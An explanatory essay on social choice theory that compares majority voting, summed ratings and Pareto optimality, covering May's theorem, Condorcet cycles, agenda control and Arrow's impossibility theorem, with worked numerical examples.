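# Combining conflicting preferences: the value judgments in majority voting, weighted averages and Pareto optimality

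## What does it mean to combine preferences that cannot all be satisfied?

Preference aggregation is the combining of several people's preferences into one decision or one ranking of the options. An electorate does this when it chooses a president, and so does a family choosing a holiday. Social choice theory, a field between economics, political science, philosophy and mathematics, studies the methods for doing this. Almost any method will select an option that everyone wants, but when people want incompatible things, the method determines whose wishes go unsatisfied.

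Three methods are common. Majority voting compares options two at a time and ranks the one more people prefer above the other. A weighted average takes a number from each person for each option, multiplies the numbers by weights and adds them up; with equal weights, it ranks the options as a plain sum would. Pareto optimality discards an option only if some available alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. Each method can seem fair on its own, but they can give different answers for the same set of preferences.

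The mathematical study of combining preferences began at the French Academy of Sciences. In July 1784 Jean-Charles de Borda read a short paper there showing that the candidate with the most votes can be the one most voters like least. The Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, published a large book on the probability of majority decisions in 1785. He favoured one-to-one majority votes between candidates, but found that the results can form a cycle, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Later generations forgot both works. Janet Heine Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, quotes a historian's remark that the theory of voting has been "discovered four times and lost three times".

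The fourth discoverer was the American economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student. Arrow began *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) by observing that capitalist democracies make social choices by voting and through the market. Earlier writers had studied the properties of voting methods one method at a time. Arrow listed the properties that a reasonable method should have, asked which methods have them all, and found that none does. The practice of adding up satisfactions comes from a different source, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Welfare economics grew out of Bentham's calculus and for a long time drew nothing from Borda or Condorcet, as the economist Amartya Sen points out in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999).

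### Five people and four options

Combining preferences starts with a fixed group of people and a fixed set of options. A preference profile lists everyone's preferences over those options. An aggregation rule turns each possible profile into one collective choice or ranking. It has to cover every possible profile because Arrow was looking for a procedure that people could adopt before anyone knew what the preferences would be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

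Even a small vote allows many possible rules for combining preferences. If five voters must each choose between two options, they can fill in their ballots in 32 ways. A rule must assign to each of these a win for one option, a win for the other, or a tie. That makes 3^32 possible rules, or nearly two quadrillion, by the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Most are absurd, such as the rule that always follows the first voter or the one that gives victory to the option with fewer votes, but we still need grounds for rejecting them.

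Suppose five people must choose one of four options, and each rates every option from 0 to 10. Three share one set of ratings and two share another.

| Option | Each of the three | Each of the two | Sum | One-to-one majority votes won | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 30 | 3 of 3 | yes |
| B | 7 | 7 | 35 | 2 of 3 | yes |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 of 3 | yes |
| D | 6 | 6 | 30 | 1 of 3 | no |

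The three methods give different results from the same five people's preferences. Under majority voting, A beats each of the other options 3 votes to 2 in one-to-one votes, which makes it the Condorcet winner. B wins under the plain sum, although it is nobody's first choice. Pareto optimality rules out D, which all five people find worse than B, but does not rank the other three, because switching between any two of them helps somebody and hurts somebody else.

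The case against D rests on the Pareto principle, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, society ranks X above Y if everyone strictly prefers X to Y. The strong form requires less agreement, ranking X above Y if at least one person prefers X and nobody prefers Y. Economists use the two fairly interchangeably (Sen's Nobel lecture has the weak form in the text and the strong form in a footnote), and the weak form is enough in this example. If one of the five people had rated D at 7, the same as B, only the strong form would rank B above D. The definition of Pareto optimal matches the strong form, because an option fails to qualify if switching to another would make even one person better off and nobody worse off.

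### Conflicts that dissolve and conflicts that remain

Some conflicts need no aggregation rule because they come from a lack of information. Jurors who vote differently on a defendant's guilt disagree about a fact, and good enough evidence would lead them to agree. Preferences often depend on factual beliefs too, so two people may want different policies only because they expect the same policy to have different results.

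Information can also turn agreement into conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off, because each overrates his own chances. They are unanimous, but there may be no estimate of the odds that would make the duel a good idea for both. If they learned the true odds, at least one would want to call it off. A preference profile records what people want but not why, so a rule that uses only the profile cannot distinguish this agreement from a better-founded one.

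Other conflicts arise because the available options are too limited. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Arrow, three bears share a pot of porridge and must decide how hot to make it. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold and Baby wants it warm. Separate bowls would resolve the conflict. Warm porridge for everyone may be a sensible compromise, but Papa and Mama would still prefer something else.

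A conflict between preferences is irreconcilable if, once people are well informed and every available option has been considered, each option still leaves someone worse off than another option would. Sen's example is the division of a cake among people who each care only about their own slice. Once they have shared out the whole cake, nobody can have more unless somebody else has less. The five-person conflict is also irreconcilable, provided that the ratings are well informed and A, B, C and D are the only options. Two people rate A at 0 when they could have had an option they rate at 10, and three people are in that position under C. B leaves everyone three points short of their favourite, and D leaves everyone four points short. A fifth option that all five people rated at 10 would remove the conflict, which is a reason to look for one before arguing about rules.

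### Where values enter

Combining preferences first requires deciding whose preferences count. If the group had included two more people who shared the minority's preferences, majority voting would have picked C, which would have beaten every rival by 4 votes to 3. The sum would still have favoured B, with 49 points to 42 for D, 40 for C and 30 for A. The preferences of the original five cannot show whether the other two belonged in the group. The same problem arises whenever some members of an electorate do not vote. Sen observes that people who do not vote are not directly represented in the result, whereas a judgment about a society's welfare cannot simply leave out its less assertive members.

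The result also depends on which options are on the list. If B is removed, A and D tie for the largest sum, and D becomes Pareto optimal because B was the only option that was better than D for everyone. Whoever draws up the list can therefore change what counts as best without changing anyone's preferences.

The kind of information a rule uses matters just as much. Ordinal preferences only rank the options, as A, B, D, C for each of the three people and C, B, D, A for each of the two. Majority voting uses only these rankings. The sum uses cardinal utilities, which are numbers that also measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose all five people had rated their options 10, 2, 1 and 0, from first choice to last. The rankings would not change, and the majority would still choose A. But B's total would fall from 35 to 10, while A would keep its 30 and now have the highest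 total too.

Cardinal numbers are still not enough to justify adding different people's ratings. A person's utility scale is like a temperature scale, in that we can move its zero or change the size of its units without changing the preferences it represents. If we multiply both minority members' ratings by four, each of them still places B seven tenths of the way from worst to best, but the totals are now 30 for A, 77 for B, 80 for C and 66 for D, and C wins. To rule this out, we have to assume that a point on one person's scale is worth as much as a point on another's. That is an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person gains or loses more than another, or is better or worse off.

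Comparing how well off people are matters separately from comparing how much they gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Arrow gives an example in which money is taken from Peter, who is rich, and given to Paul, who is starving. Paul favors the transfer and Peter opposes it. If Peter is instead poor and Paul rich, Paul still favors the transfer and Peter still opposes it. Their rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those rankings must treat the two transfers alike.

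People have long disagreed about whether anyone can make such comparisons. Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", which was the prevailing view among economists at the time. Sen replies that few people would hesitate to say that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. This is a good reply to the claim that all comparisons are meaningless, but it does not show that one stranger's 7 equals another's. Sen also argues that rough comparisons are often enough, and the five-person example supports this. B has the largest sum as long as a point for each of the two is worth between about 0.65 and 3.5 points for each of the three, so someone who knows only that the exchange rate is within that range can still say which option has the largest sum.

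Even when the people, options and information are fixed, people still have to choose a rule for combining the rankings. The Borda rule gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking and adds them up. With four options, a first place earns 4 points, a second place 3, a third 2 and a last place 1. A then has 14 points, B has 15, C has 11 and D has 10, so the Borda rule picks B, while majority voting picks A from the same rankings. If D drops out and the remaining places earn 3, 2 and 1, A wins by 11 points to B's 10, although no one has changed their mind about A and B.

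In *On elections by ballot*, Borda justified the points by assuming that the step from first place to second is worth the same as the step from second to third, because nobody has reason to suppose otherwise. He also assumed that a given place counts the same on every voter's list, because the voters are equals. In his example, 21 voters rank three candidates, who receive 8, 7 and 6 first places. The candidate with 8 first places comes last on the other 13 lists, and the points reverse the order, giving the three candidates 37, 42 and 47 respectively.

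Condorcet was not persuaded. He constructed an election with 81 voters in which one candidate beats both rivals head to head, the closer of them by 41 votes to 40, and still loses under Borda's method. In the five-person case, giving enough extra points for first place would make A the winner again. In Condorcet's example, as Barnett notes, Borda's winner stays the same however one sets the points for first and second place. The two men were in effect arguing over whether a candidate with a narrow majority should defeat a rival who ranks higher on the voters' lists overall, which counting votes could not settle.

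### What an embedded value judgment is

An embedded value judgment here is a choice between rules when the preferences do not determine which rule to use. The ratings in the table show that A has majority support and B has the largest sum, but they do not show whether the majority or the sum should decide.

Asking the five people which rule they want does not settle the matter if each of them judges a rule only by the option it delivers, because each rule then selects itself. Majority voting delivers A and adding up the ratings delivers B, so three people want majority voting and two want the sum. Majority voting wins by 3 to 2 if they decide by majority, but the sum wins by 35 to 30 if they decide by adding up their ratings.

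Arrow openly called the conditions he imposed on aggregation rules "value judgments". People can still give reasons for preferring one rule to another, and those reasons depend a good deal on what the rule is for. Sen finds voting entirely natural for elections and committees but altogether unsuitable for judging how well a society is doing, because ballots don't show who is badly off. Some reasons also rest partly on facts that people can investigate. For example, anyone who favours adding up ratings should want to know whether a rating of 7 tracks how much a person cares.

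## What value judgments does majority voting make?

The best-known defence of majority voting is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. May set out four conditions for a rule that chooses between two options and showed that simple majority is the only rule that meets them all. Each condition expresses a value that some group or institution has given up.

Universal domain requires the rule to give a result, if only a tie, for every possible preference profile, however divided the voters are. A group that acts only by consensus does not meet this condition, because it has no procedure for when members keep disagreeing. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if voters swap preferences with each other, so nobody's vote counts for more than anyone else's. Companies that give shareholders one vote per share reject anonymity, as do legislatures that weight representatives'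 votes by the population each represents. *The Perversity of Weighted Voting* criticises such weighting in legislatures for violating other intuitive conditions on a fair vote.

Neutrality requires the rule to treat both options alike, with no advantage for the status quo. Requiring a two-thirds vote to amend a constitution is a deliberate departure from neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the presumption of innocence as another case where favouring one option may be justified. Positive responsiveness requires that a vote changed in an option's favour never hurts that option, and that it breaks a tie. A jury that must be unanimous for either verdict does not meet this condition, because if it is split six to six and one juror switches sides, it is still hung.

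With five voters and two options, there are nearly two quadrillion possible rules, and May's conditions eliminate all but one. Under anonymity, only the number of votes for each option can matter. There are six possible counts, from 5–0 to 0–5, and a rule can assign a win, a loss or a tie to each, which leaves 3^6 = 729 rules. Neutrality requires the result to reverse when the counts are swapped, as from 3–2 to 2–3, which leaves 27. These still include a rule that declares a tie unless at least four voters agree, and one that picks the option with fewer votes.

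Positive responsiveness eliminates 26 of the 27 rules. Suppose that under some rule X does not win with 3 votes to Y's 2. By neutrality, Y does not win with 3 votes to X's 2 either, so X at least ties with only 2 votes. If one of Y's voters then switches to X, positive responsiveness makes X the winner. But X now has 3 votes to Y's 2, and we assumed that X does not win with that count.

### Being right and getting one's way

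May's conditions concern only how a rule treats votes and options, but two other arguments for majority voting concern its results. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the same 1785 book as his cycles, treats voting as a way of finding the truth. Suppose three jurors must decide whether a defendant is guilty, and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is higher than any one juror's 0.6. With 101 jurors the probability is about 0.98, and it approaches 1 as the jury grows.

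The same arithmetic makes a majority verdict less reliable than a single juror's when each juror is right less than half the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, three of them reach the right verdict with probability 0.352, and 101 of them almost never do. The arithmetic also assumes that jurors judge independently. If everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the majority is only as reliable as those few, and if all the jurors have seen the same misleading evidence, even a large jury will probably be wrong.

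The theorem also assumes that voters are answering a question with a correct answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. But when three people want A and two want B because of what each would get out of it, nobody is making a mistake, and a larger majority for A would not be evidence that A is better. If the voters were instead asked which option is best for the group, their votes might count as evidence, provided that this question has a correct answer and that people vote on it rather than on what they want for themselves.

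The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor gave an argument that does not depend on such a fact. Suppose each voter gets 1 if the group's decision matches their vote and 0 if it does not, and is equally likely to prefer either option. Majority rule then gives voters a better chance of getting their way than any other rule that gives them all the same chance. If five people's preferences are like independent coin tosses, each gets their way 69% of the time under majority rule. This falls to 62.5% if change requires four votes out of five, and to 53% if it requires all five. A dictator would get their way every time, but the other four would get theirs only half the time.

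### What a majority can ignore

Rae and Taylor's argument gives every win the same value, however much the voter cares. In the five-person example, three people rate A 3 points above B and two rate B 7 points above A. Majority voting picks A, so three people gain a total of 9 points and two lose a total of 14. A would still win if the three gained only a hundredth of a point each. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) discusses a measure of this problem called distortion. It measures how bad the winner can be for total welfare when a voting rule has limited information about utilities, and it has no upper limit without further assumptions.

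Ignoring intensity can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose three neighbours vote separately on three repairs, each of which would give a different neighbour 5 points and take 1 point from each of the other two. Every repair fails by 2 votes to 1, so each neighbour is on the winning side twice. Yet carrying out all three repairs would have left each of them 3 points better off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, describe this as a paradox of referendums, in which "no" can win on every issue although everyone would prefer "yes" on all of them to "no" on all of them.

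Rae and Taylor also assumed that each voter is equally likely to be on either side. This is false when 60% of an electorate regularly votes together against the other 40%. Members of the minority have the same votes as everyone else but lose every time. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that members of persistent minorities are not really the political equals of the majority, because power also comes from the number of people who vote the same way. On this view, institutions that depart from strict majority rule, such as federalism, can serve equality. May's anonymity condition does not rule out persistent minorities, because it applies to one decision at a time.

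Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose replacing equal votes with a principle of proportionality: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the choice affects their interests, which they understand in terms of human flourishing. Strong feelings about an issue don't by themselves give someone a stake in it. People have roughly equal stakes in a general election, so they should have equal votes. If a decision affects only one person, that person alone should make it, so the principle can also justify individual rights.

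If stakes are measured by the ratings, the three people who prefer A to B now have 3 votes each and the two who prefer B have 7 each. B wins by 14 votes to 9. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that voting of this kind always ranks the options consistently, if the weights are recalculated for every pair of options. The reason is simple. Each person's weighted vote is their rating of one option minus their rating of the other, so the result of the vote is just the difference between the two options' totals. (Their version first adjusts the ratings so that gains to badly off people count for more.)

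Weighting votes by stakes gives up much of what distinguished majority voting from adding up ratings. The option with the larger total wins, so the result depends on comparing stakes between people, which counting heads avoids. Somebody has to measure the stakes, and people have an incentive to exaggerate them. Flanigan and colleagues find that knowing something about voters' stakes is enough to limit how bad the winner can be. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl suggest in *Voting Squared* that voters could show how much they care by buying votes, with the price rising as the square of the number bought. If they pay in money, though, a rich person with only a mild preference can buy votes with little sacrifice. Weighting also doesn't help a persistent minority whose members have the same stakes as everyone else, because 60 people still outvote 40 when their stakes are equal.

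### Cycles and control of the agenda

With three or more options, majorities can contradict one another. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem sit on a council that can pay for only one project.

| | Ann | Bob | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | park | library | road |
| Second choice | library | road | park |
| Third choice | road | park | library |

Ann and Cem prefer the park to the library, Ann and Bob prefer the library to the road, and Bob and Cem prefer the road to the park. Whichever project the council chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. A rule that treats the members alike and the projects alike must declare a three-way tie, which a lottery could break. Arrow's theorem extends the difficulty to a much wider class of rules. Stake-weighting would also produce a tie if each member rated their first, second and third choices 10, 5 and 0, because each majority of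 two would gain 10 points in total and the outvoted member would lose 10.

If the council votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the order of voting decides the outcome. A chair who wants the park can get it by starting with the library against the road, because the library wins and then loses to the park. Starting with the road against the park would lead to choosing the library, and starting with the park against the library would lead to choosing the road.

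This power can reach far when policies differ along several dimensions, such as the levels of several taxes. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, the political scientist Richard McKelvey (1979) proved that a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, even to one that everybody likes less than some alternative. Dividing money by majority vote is similarly unstable. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem start with 30 dollars each, and each cares only about their own share.

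| Proposal | Ann | Bob | Cem | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First vote | 45 | 45 | 0 | Ann and Bob |
| Second vote | 46 | 0 | 1 | Ann and Cem |
| Third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | Bob and Cem |

Every proposal passes by 2 votes to 1. After three votes, most of the money has gone to waste and all three voters are much poorer than when they started.

These voters are short-sighted, since they compare only the two divisions in front of them. McKelvey's original 1976 result made the same assumption. Later work suggested that voters who look ahead can restrain whoever sets the agenda, but *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that this protection can fail if the agenda setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote.

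In their example, the status quo is Z and the chair, who does not vote, ranks the options W, X, Y, Z. The three voters are again called Ann, Bob and Cem. Ann ranks the options Z, W, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, W; and Cem ranks them Y, Z, W, X. All three prefer Z to W. The chair has three rounds and proposes Y, then X, then W, and every proposal passes even though the voters foresee the outcome. They would like to reject everything and keep Z, but they know that if Z were still in place in the last round, the chair would propose Y, and Bob and Cem would accept it. Working backwards, the voters can see that rejecting Y in the first round leads to X, while accepting it leads to W. Ann and Cem prefer W to X, so they accept Y.

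Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the chair gets their favourite policy whenever every other policy has an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in standard models with three or more policy dimensions, and when the chair can attach payments to a proposal. The result also depends on a deadline. In similar models where bargaining can go on forever, the chance to reopen a decision greatly limits the chair.

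Real agendas may also be less powerful than McKelvey's theorem suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller find that it is much easier to lead a series of votes towards the centre of the voters' preferences than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. Some theorists welcome cycles as a protection for minorities. If no majority is stable, a group that loses a vote can later win over part of the majority with a different proposal.

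### How often majorities cycle

The simplest estimates assume that every voter is equally likely to hold any of the possible rankings. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (about 5.6%) produce a cycle. In a very large electorate, the chance of a cycle is higher. A voter who ranks X above Y will also rank X above Z two times out of three, which gives X's margins over Y and Z a correlation of one third. The chance that X wins both votes is then 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 30.4%. The same is true of Y and Z, so there is a Condorcet winner about 91.2% of the time and a cycle in the remaining 8.8%.

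The estimate depends heavily on how one models random voters. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives 1 in 16, assuming that all ways of dividing a large electorate among the six rankings are equally likely. Cycles become more common with more options. They also become much more common when every one-to-one vote is close to a tie, according to *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018).

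Real elections lack a Condorcet winner far less often. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examined the ballots from nearly 2,000 elections in which voters ranked the candidates. A Condorcet winner was missing from 2 of 538 American elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish ones and none of the 328 Australian ones, less than 1% overall.

One of the two American cases was a 2022 race for a school board seat in Oakland, California. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) gives the full counts. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 12,421 votes to 12,165, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. Hutchinson was the rightful winner under the official method, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes. Manigo had the fewest, by 37 votes. If Resnick had not run, Manigo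 would have won.

Surveys covering many more countries have produced similar results. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used voters' ratings of parties and candidates to reconstruct their rankings in 253 national elections across 59 countries. The 2011 presidential election in Peru was the only one in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner, and that cycle disappeared once they corrected for groups of voters missing from the sample. Five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates they checked formed a cycle. They argue that cycles are rare because most voters judge parties largely by how close they are on a left–right scale, so few people rank the party in the middle last.

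Groups with less of this shared structure are more likely to lack a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić also looked at 22,309 online polls, typically with many options and few voters, and about 26% had no Condorcet winner. In the varied collection of rankings studied in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), only 37% of the rankings of cities had an option that beat all the others. Another 28% had an option that tied with at least one other but lost to none. We therefore can't infer much from national elections about a committee dividing a budget, where people want money for themselves and there may be no middle option to agree on.

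Where cycles do not arise, there is a strong case for majority voting even with many options. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if the possible preferences allow any rule to satisfy a list of conditions, including anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto principle and resistance to strategic voting, then majority rule is the only one that does. But many elections do not use head-to-head majority votes. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, the Republican Nick Begich would have beaten each rival head-to-head, but he had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated first. Barbaro and Kurella's data suggest that Vicente Fox, who won Mexico's presidency in 2000 with the most votes, would have lost head-to-head to each main rival.

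### Majorities on linked questions

Majority voting can also produce contradictions when people are judging facts rather than choosing between options. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract. They agree that the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
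|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) treats this and Condorcet's cycle as cases of the same problem. In a cycle, each voter's answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Is X better than Y?" form a ranking, but the majority's answers do not. The judges' answers have to be consistent with a legal rule rather than form a ranking.

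The court could vote on the two underlying questions and derive the verdict from the answers. The defendant would then be liable, although two of the three judges reject that verdict. The court could instead vote only on the verdict and find for the defendant, although no reason for that verdict has majority support. Counting the judges' votes cannot settle whether their reasons or their conclusions should take priority.

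The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for linked questions like these, no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all the judges alike, decide every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always give complete and consistent answers. A court that derives its verdict from the two underlying questions gives up the third requirement, because it ignores the judges' votes on liability.

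## What does Arrow's theorem rule out, and what does each way around it cost?

List and Pettit's result belongs to a family that began with Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that turn people's rankings of the options, ties included, into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions in their modern form:

1. Universal domain, which May also required: the rule covers every possible preference profile. For three people and three options there are 2,197 profiles, counting those with ties.
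2. Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking. A complete ranking compares every pair of options, even if only to call them level. In a transitive ranking, if X is at least as high as Y and Y is at least as high as Z, then X is at least as high as Z.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, society ranks X above Y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank X against Y.
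5. Non-dictatorship: there is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets them all when there are two options, but with three or more it fails the second condition because majorities can cycle. Non-dictatorship is much weaker than May's anonymity, so the theorem also covers rules that give some people more votes than others.

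### How the proof works

Call a group decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever every member of the group does, no matter what anyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the group of all people is decisive. The proof shows that some smaller group must be decisive too, and repeating the argument narrows the group to one person.

The proof begins by showing that a group that gets its way on one pair of options gets its way on every pair. Suppose that, among the council's three projects from the last section, some group gets the park ranked above the library whenever all its members prefer the park and everyone else prefers the library. Suppose also that the members rank the projects park, library, road, while everyone else puts the library first and ranks the other two in any order. Society ranks the park above the library because the group gets its way on that pair, and the library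 above the road because everyone does. By transitivity, it ranks the park above the road. We assumed nothing about how outsiders rank the park against the road, and by independence no other preferences can affect that comparison. So the group gets the park ranked above the road whatever the outsiders want.

The same reasoning puts the road above the library in the collective ranking if the group's members rank the projects road, park, library and everyone else ranks the park last, with the road and library in either order. Repeating these two steps covers every pair of projects, so the group is decisive.

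The last step is to show that if Ann and Bob are decisive together, one of them is decisive alone. Suppose the council has its original preferences: Ann ranks the projects park, library, road; Bob ranks them library, road, park; and Cem ranks them road, park, library. Ann and Bob both prefer the library to the road, so society ranks the library above the road. If society also ranks the park above the road, Ann has prevailed against Bob and Cem. If it does not, the road is at least level with the park, so the library is above the park too, and Bob has prevailed against Ann and Cem. In both cases, one person has prevailed on one pair against everybody else, and we have just seen that such a person prevails on every pair.

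In a larger population, Ann and Bob stand for two parts of a decisive group and Cem for everyone outside it. One of the two parts must be decisive, so we can keep splitting the decisive part until we reach a single person, who is a dictator. With infinitely many people the splitting might never end, which is why the theorem requires a finite number. Starr and Moon (2010) use the same cyclical profile for this step, so Condorcet's cycle, which seemed to be a defect of majority voting, also helps prove that the other rules fail.

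### Ruling out some preferences

Majority voting fails only because some profiles produce cycles, so it would meet the other four conditions if those profiles never came up. Arrow accepted that a rule need not cover preferences that people are known not to have. For example, if everyone cares only about their own slice of a cake, the rule need not cover people who want a smaller one. That restriction still allows cycles, as the votes on dividing 90 dollars showed, but other restrictions prevent them.

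The best-known restriction on preferences is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The three bears' preferences about porridge are single-peaked, since Papa ranks the temperatures hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks them cold, warm, hot; and Baby ranks them warm, hot, cold. Warm beats each of the others by 2 votes to 1, and hot beats cold by 2 to 1, so there is no cycle. Black proved that single-peaked preferences never produce a cycle when the number of voters is odd, and that the winner is the favourite of the median voter, here Baby, whose favourite is in the middle when everyone's favourites are put in order along the line.

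No such line exists for the council's projects. With three options on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but each project is somebody's last choice. Sen found a broader condition that still prevents cycles, generalising the earlier results of Black and others (Mintz-Woo 2009, *"A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions" by Amartya K. Sen*). Any three options must include one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. The number of voters who are not indifferent among all three must also be odd.

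With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority result intransitive even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose one voter ranks the options C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. These preferences are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A, so the result is not transitive. The economist Hervé Moulin's solution adds a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. This restores a transitive ranking, but someone has to choose the phantom's ranking, and that choice breaks ties in favour of some options.

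The bigger problem with restricting preferences is that no voting rule can make people's preferences fit the restriction. The left–right scale may keep national elections free of cycles, and some theorists hope that discussion will make preferences more single-peaked, but a constitution has to work even when neither helps. Restrictions also help other rules less than they help majority voting. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) finds that the Borda rule satisfies independence only on small sets of possible rankings, which leave few options with any chance of winning.

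Some economists objected to considering more than one profile. Ian Little argued in 1952 that if tastes change we have "a new world and a new order", and the new collective ranking need not resemble the old one. Independence compares what a rule does in different profiles, so it does not constrain someone who wants to rank options only for the preferences people actually have. But this approach abandons Arrow's aim of finding a procedure that people could adopt in advance. There are also versions of the theorem for a single profile, which require a rule to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the pattern of preferences over them is the same. Paul Samuelson, who shared Little's view, ridiculed this requirement because it prevents a rule from distinguishing a transfer to a poor person from a transfer to a rich one.

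### Accepting less than a full ranking

The economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow for expecting a group to have the consistent preferences of a single person. Arrow later defended transitivity on different grounds. A transitive ranking prevents the choice from depending on the path taken to it, as the council's choice depended on the order of votes. Charles Plott showed that transitive strict preferences are enough to prevent this, so that if society ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it ranks X above Z. Ties need not be transitive, so X can be level with Y, and Y with Z, without X being level with Z.

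This blocks the last part of Arrow's proof. Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that spreading power needs only transitive strict preferences, whereas shrinking the group needs full transitivity. In the council's case, shrinking the group relied on the road being "at least level" with the park. Without that step, we can't prove there is a dictator.

The rules that remain are still unattractive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every rule that meets the weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions is an oligarchy. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014) describes an oligarchy as a unique set of people, or a single dictator, who carry any issue on which they agree and produce indifference on any issue that divides them, so each member has a veto.

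If the rule has to treat everyone alike, everyone must belong to the oligarchy. In the five-person example, society would then rank B above D, because all five people do, and treat every other pair as tied. D would tie with A, and A with B, even though B ranks above D. This treats all five people equally but leaves the choice among A, B and C undecided, much as Pareto optimality does. A smaller oligarchy would settle more of these comparisons, but only by ignoring some people's preferences.

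Other ways of weakening transitivity do not help much. One is to treat options as tied when the difference between them is too small to notice, though many such differences can add up to a noticeable one. Blair and Pollak's *Collective rationality and dictatorship* shows that such rankings still lead to a dictator if there are at least four options. Another is to replace transitivity with a ban on cycles. According to *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021), several theorems from the 1970s and 1980s show that this still gives some people vetoes, at least under certain further conditions.

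### Overruling everyone, or obeying one person

Giving up weak Pareto helps even less. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* cites a result by Yasusuke Murakami and Robert Wilson about rules under which any option can rank above any other for some profile. If such a rule meets universal domain, social ordering and independence, it has either a dictator or an inverse dictator, whose strict preferences the social ranking always reverses. Under any other rule that meets these three conditions, there is at least one option that can never rank above a particular other option, however many people prefer it.

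Few people would want to give up non-dictatorship, although Arrow's definition of a dictator covers some harmless cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee member called Zelig, who has no views and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows other people. Universal domain rules out this kind of harmless dictator, because it includes profiles in which everyone else wants the opposite of what the dictator wants and the dictator still wins.

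### Letting other options count

The Borda rule, which gives each option one point for every option ranked below it, meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence. In the earlier five-person example, adding D changes the winner from A to B, although everyone ranks D below B. Without D, A has 6 points, B has 5 and C has 4. With D, B gains a point from all five people and A gains one from only three, so B beats A by 10 to 9.

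Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition compares different rankings of the same list of options. Arrow blurred this with an example in which a candidate dies after the vote, which changes the list but need not change the rankings. The Borda rule fails the strict version too. If all four options are available and everyone ranks D last, A beats B by 11 points to 10. If people then come to like D more and rank it where they do in the earlier example, B beats A by 10 to 9, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

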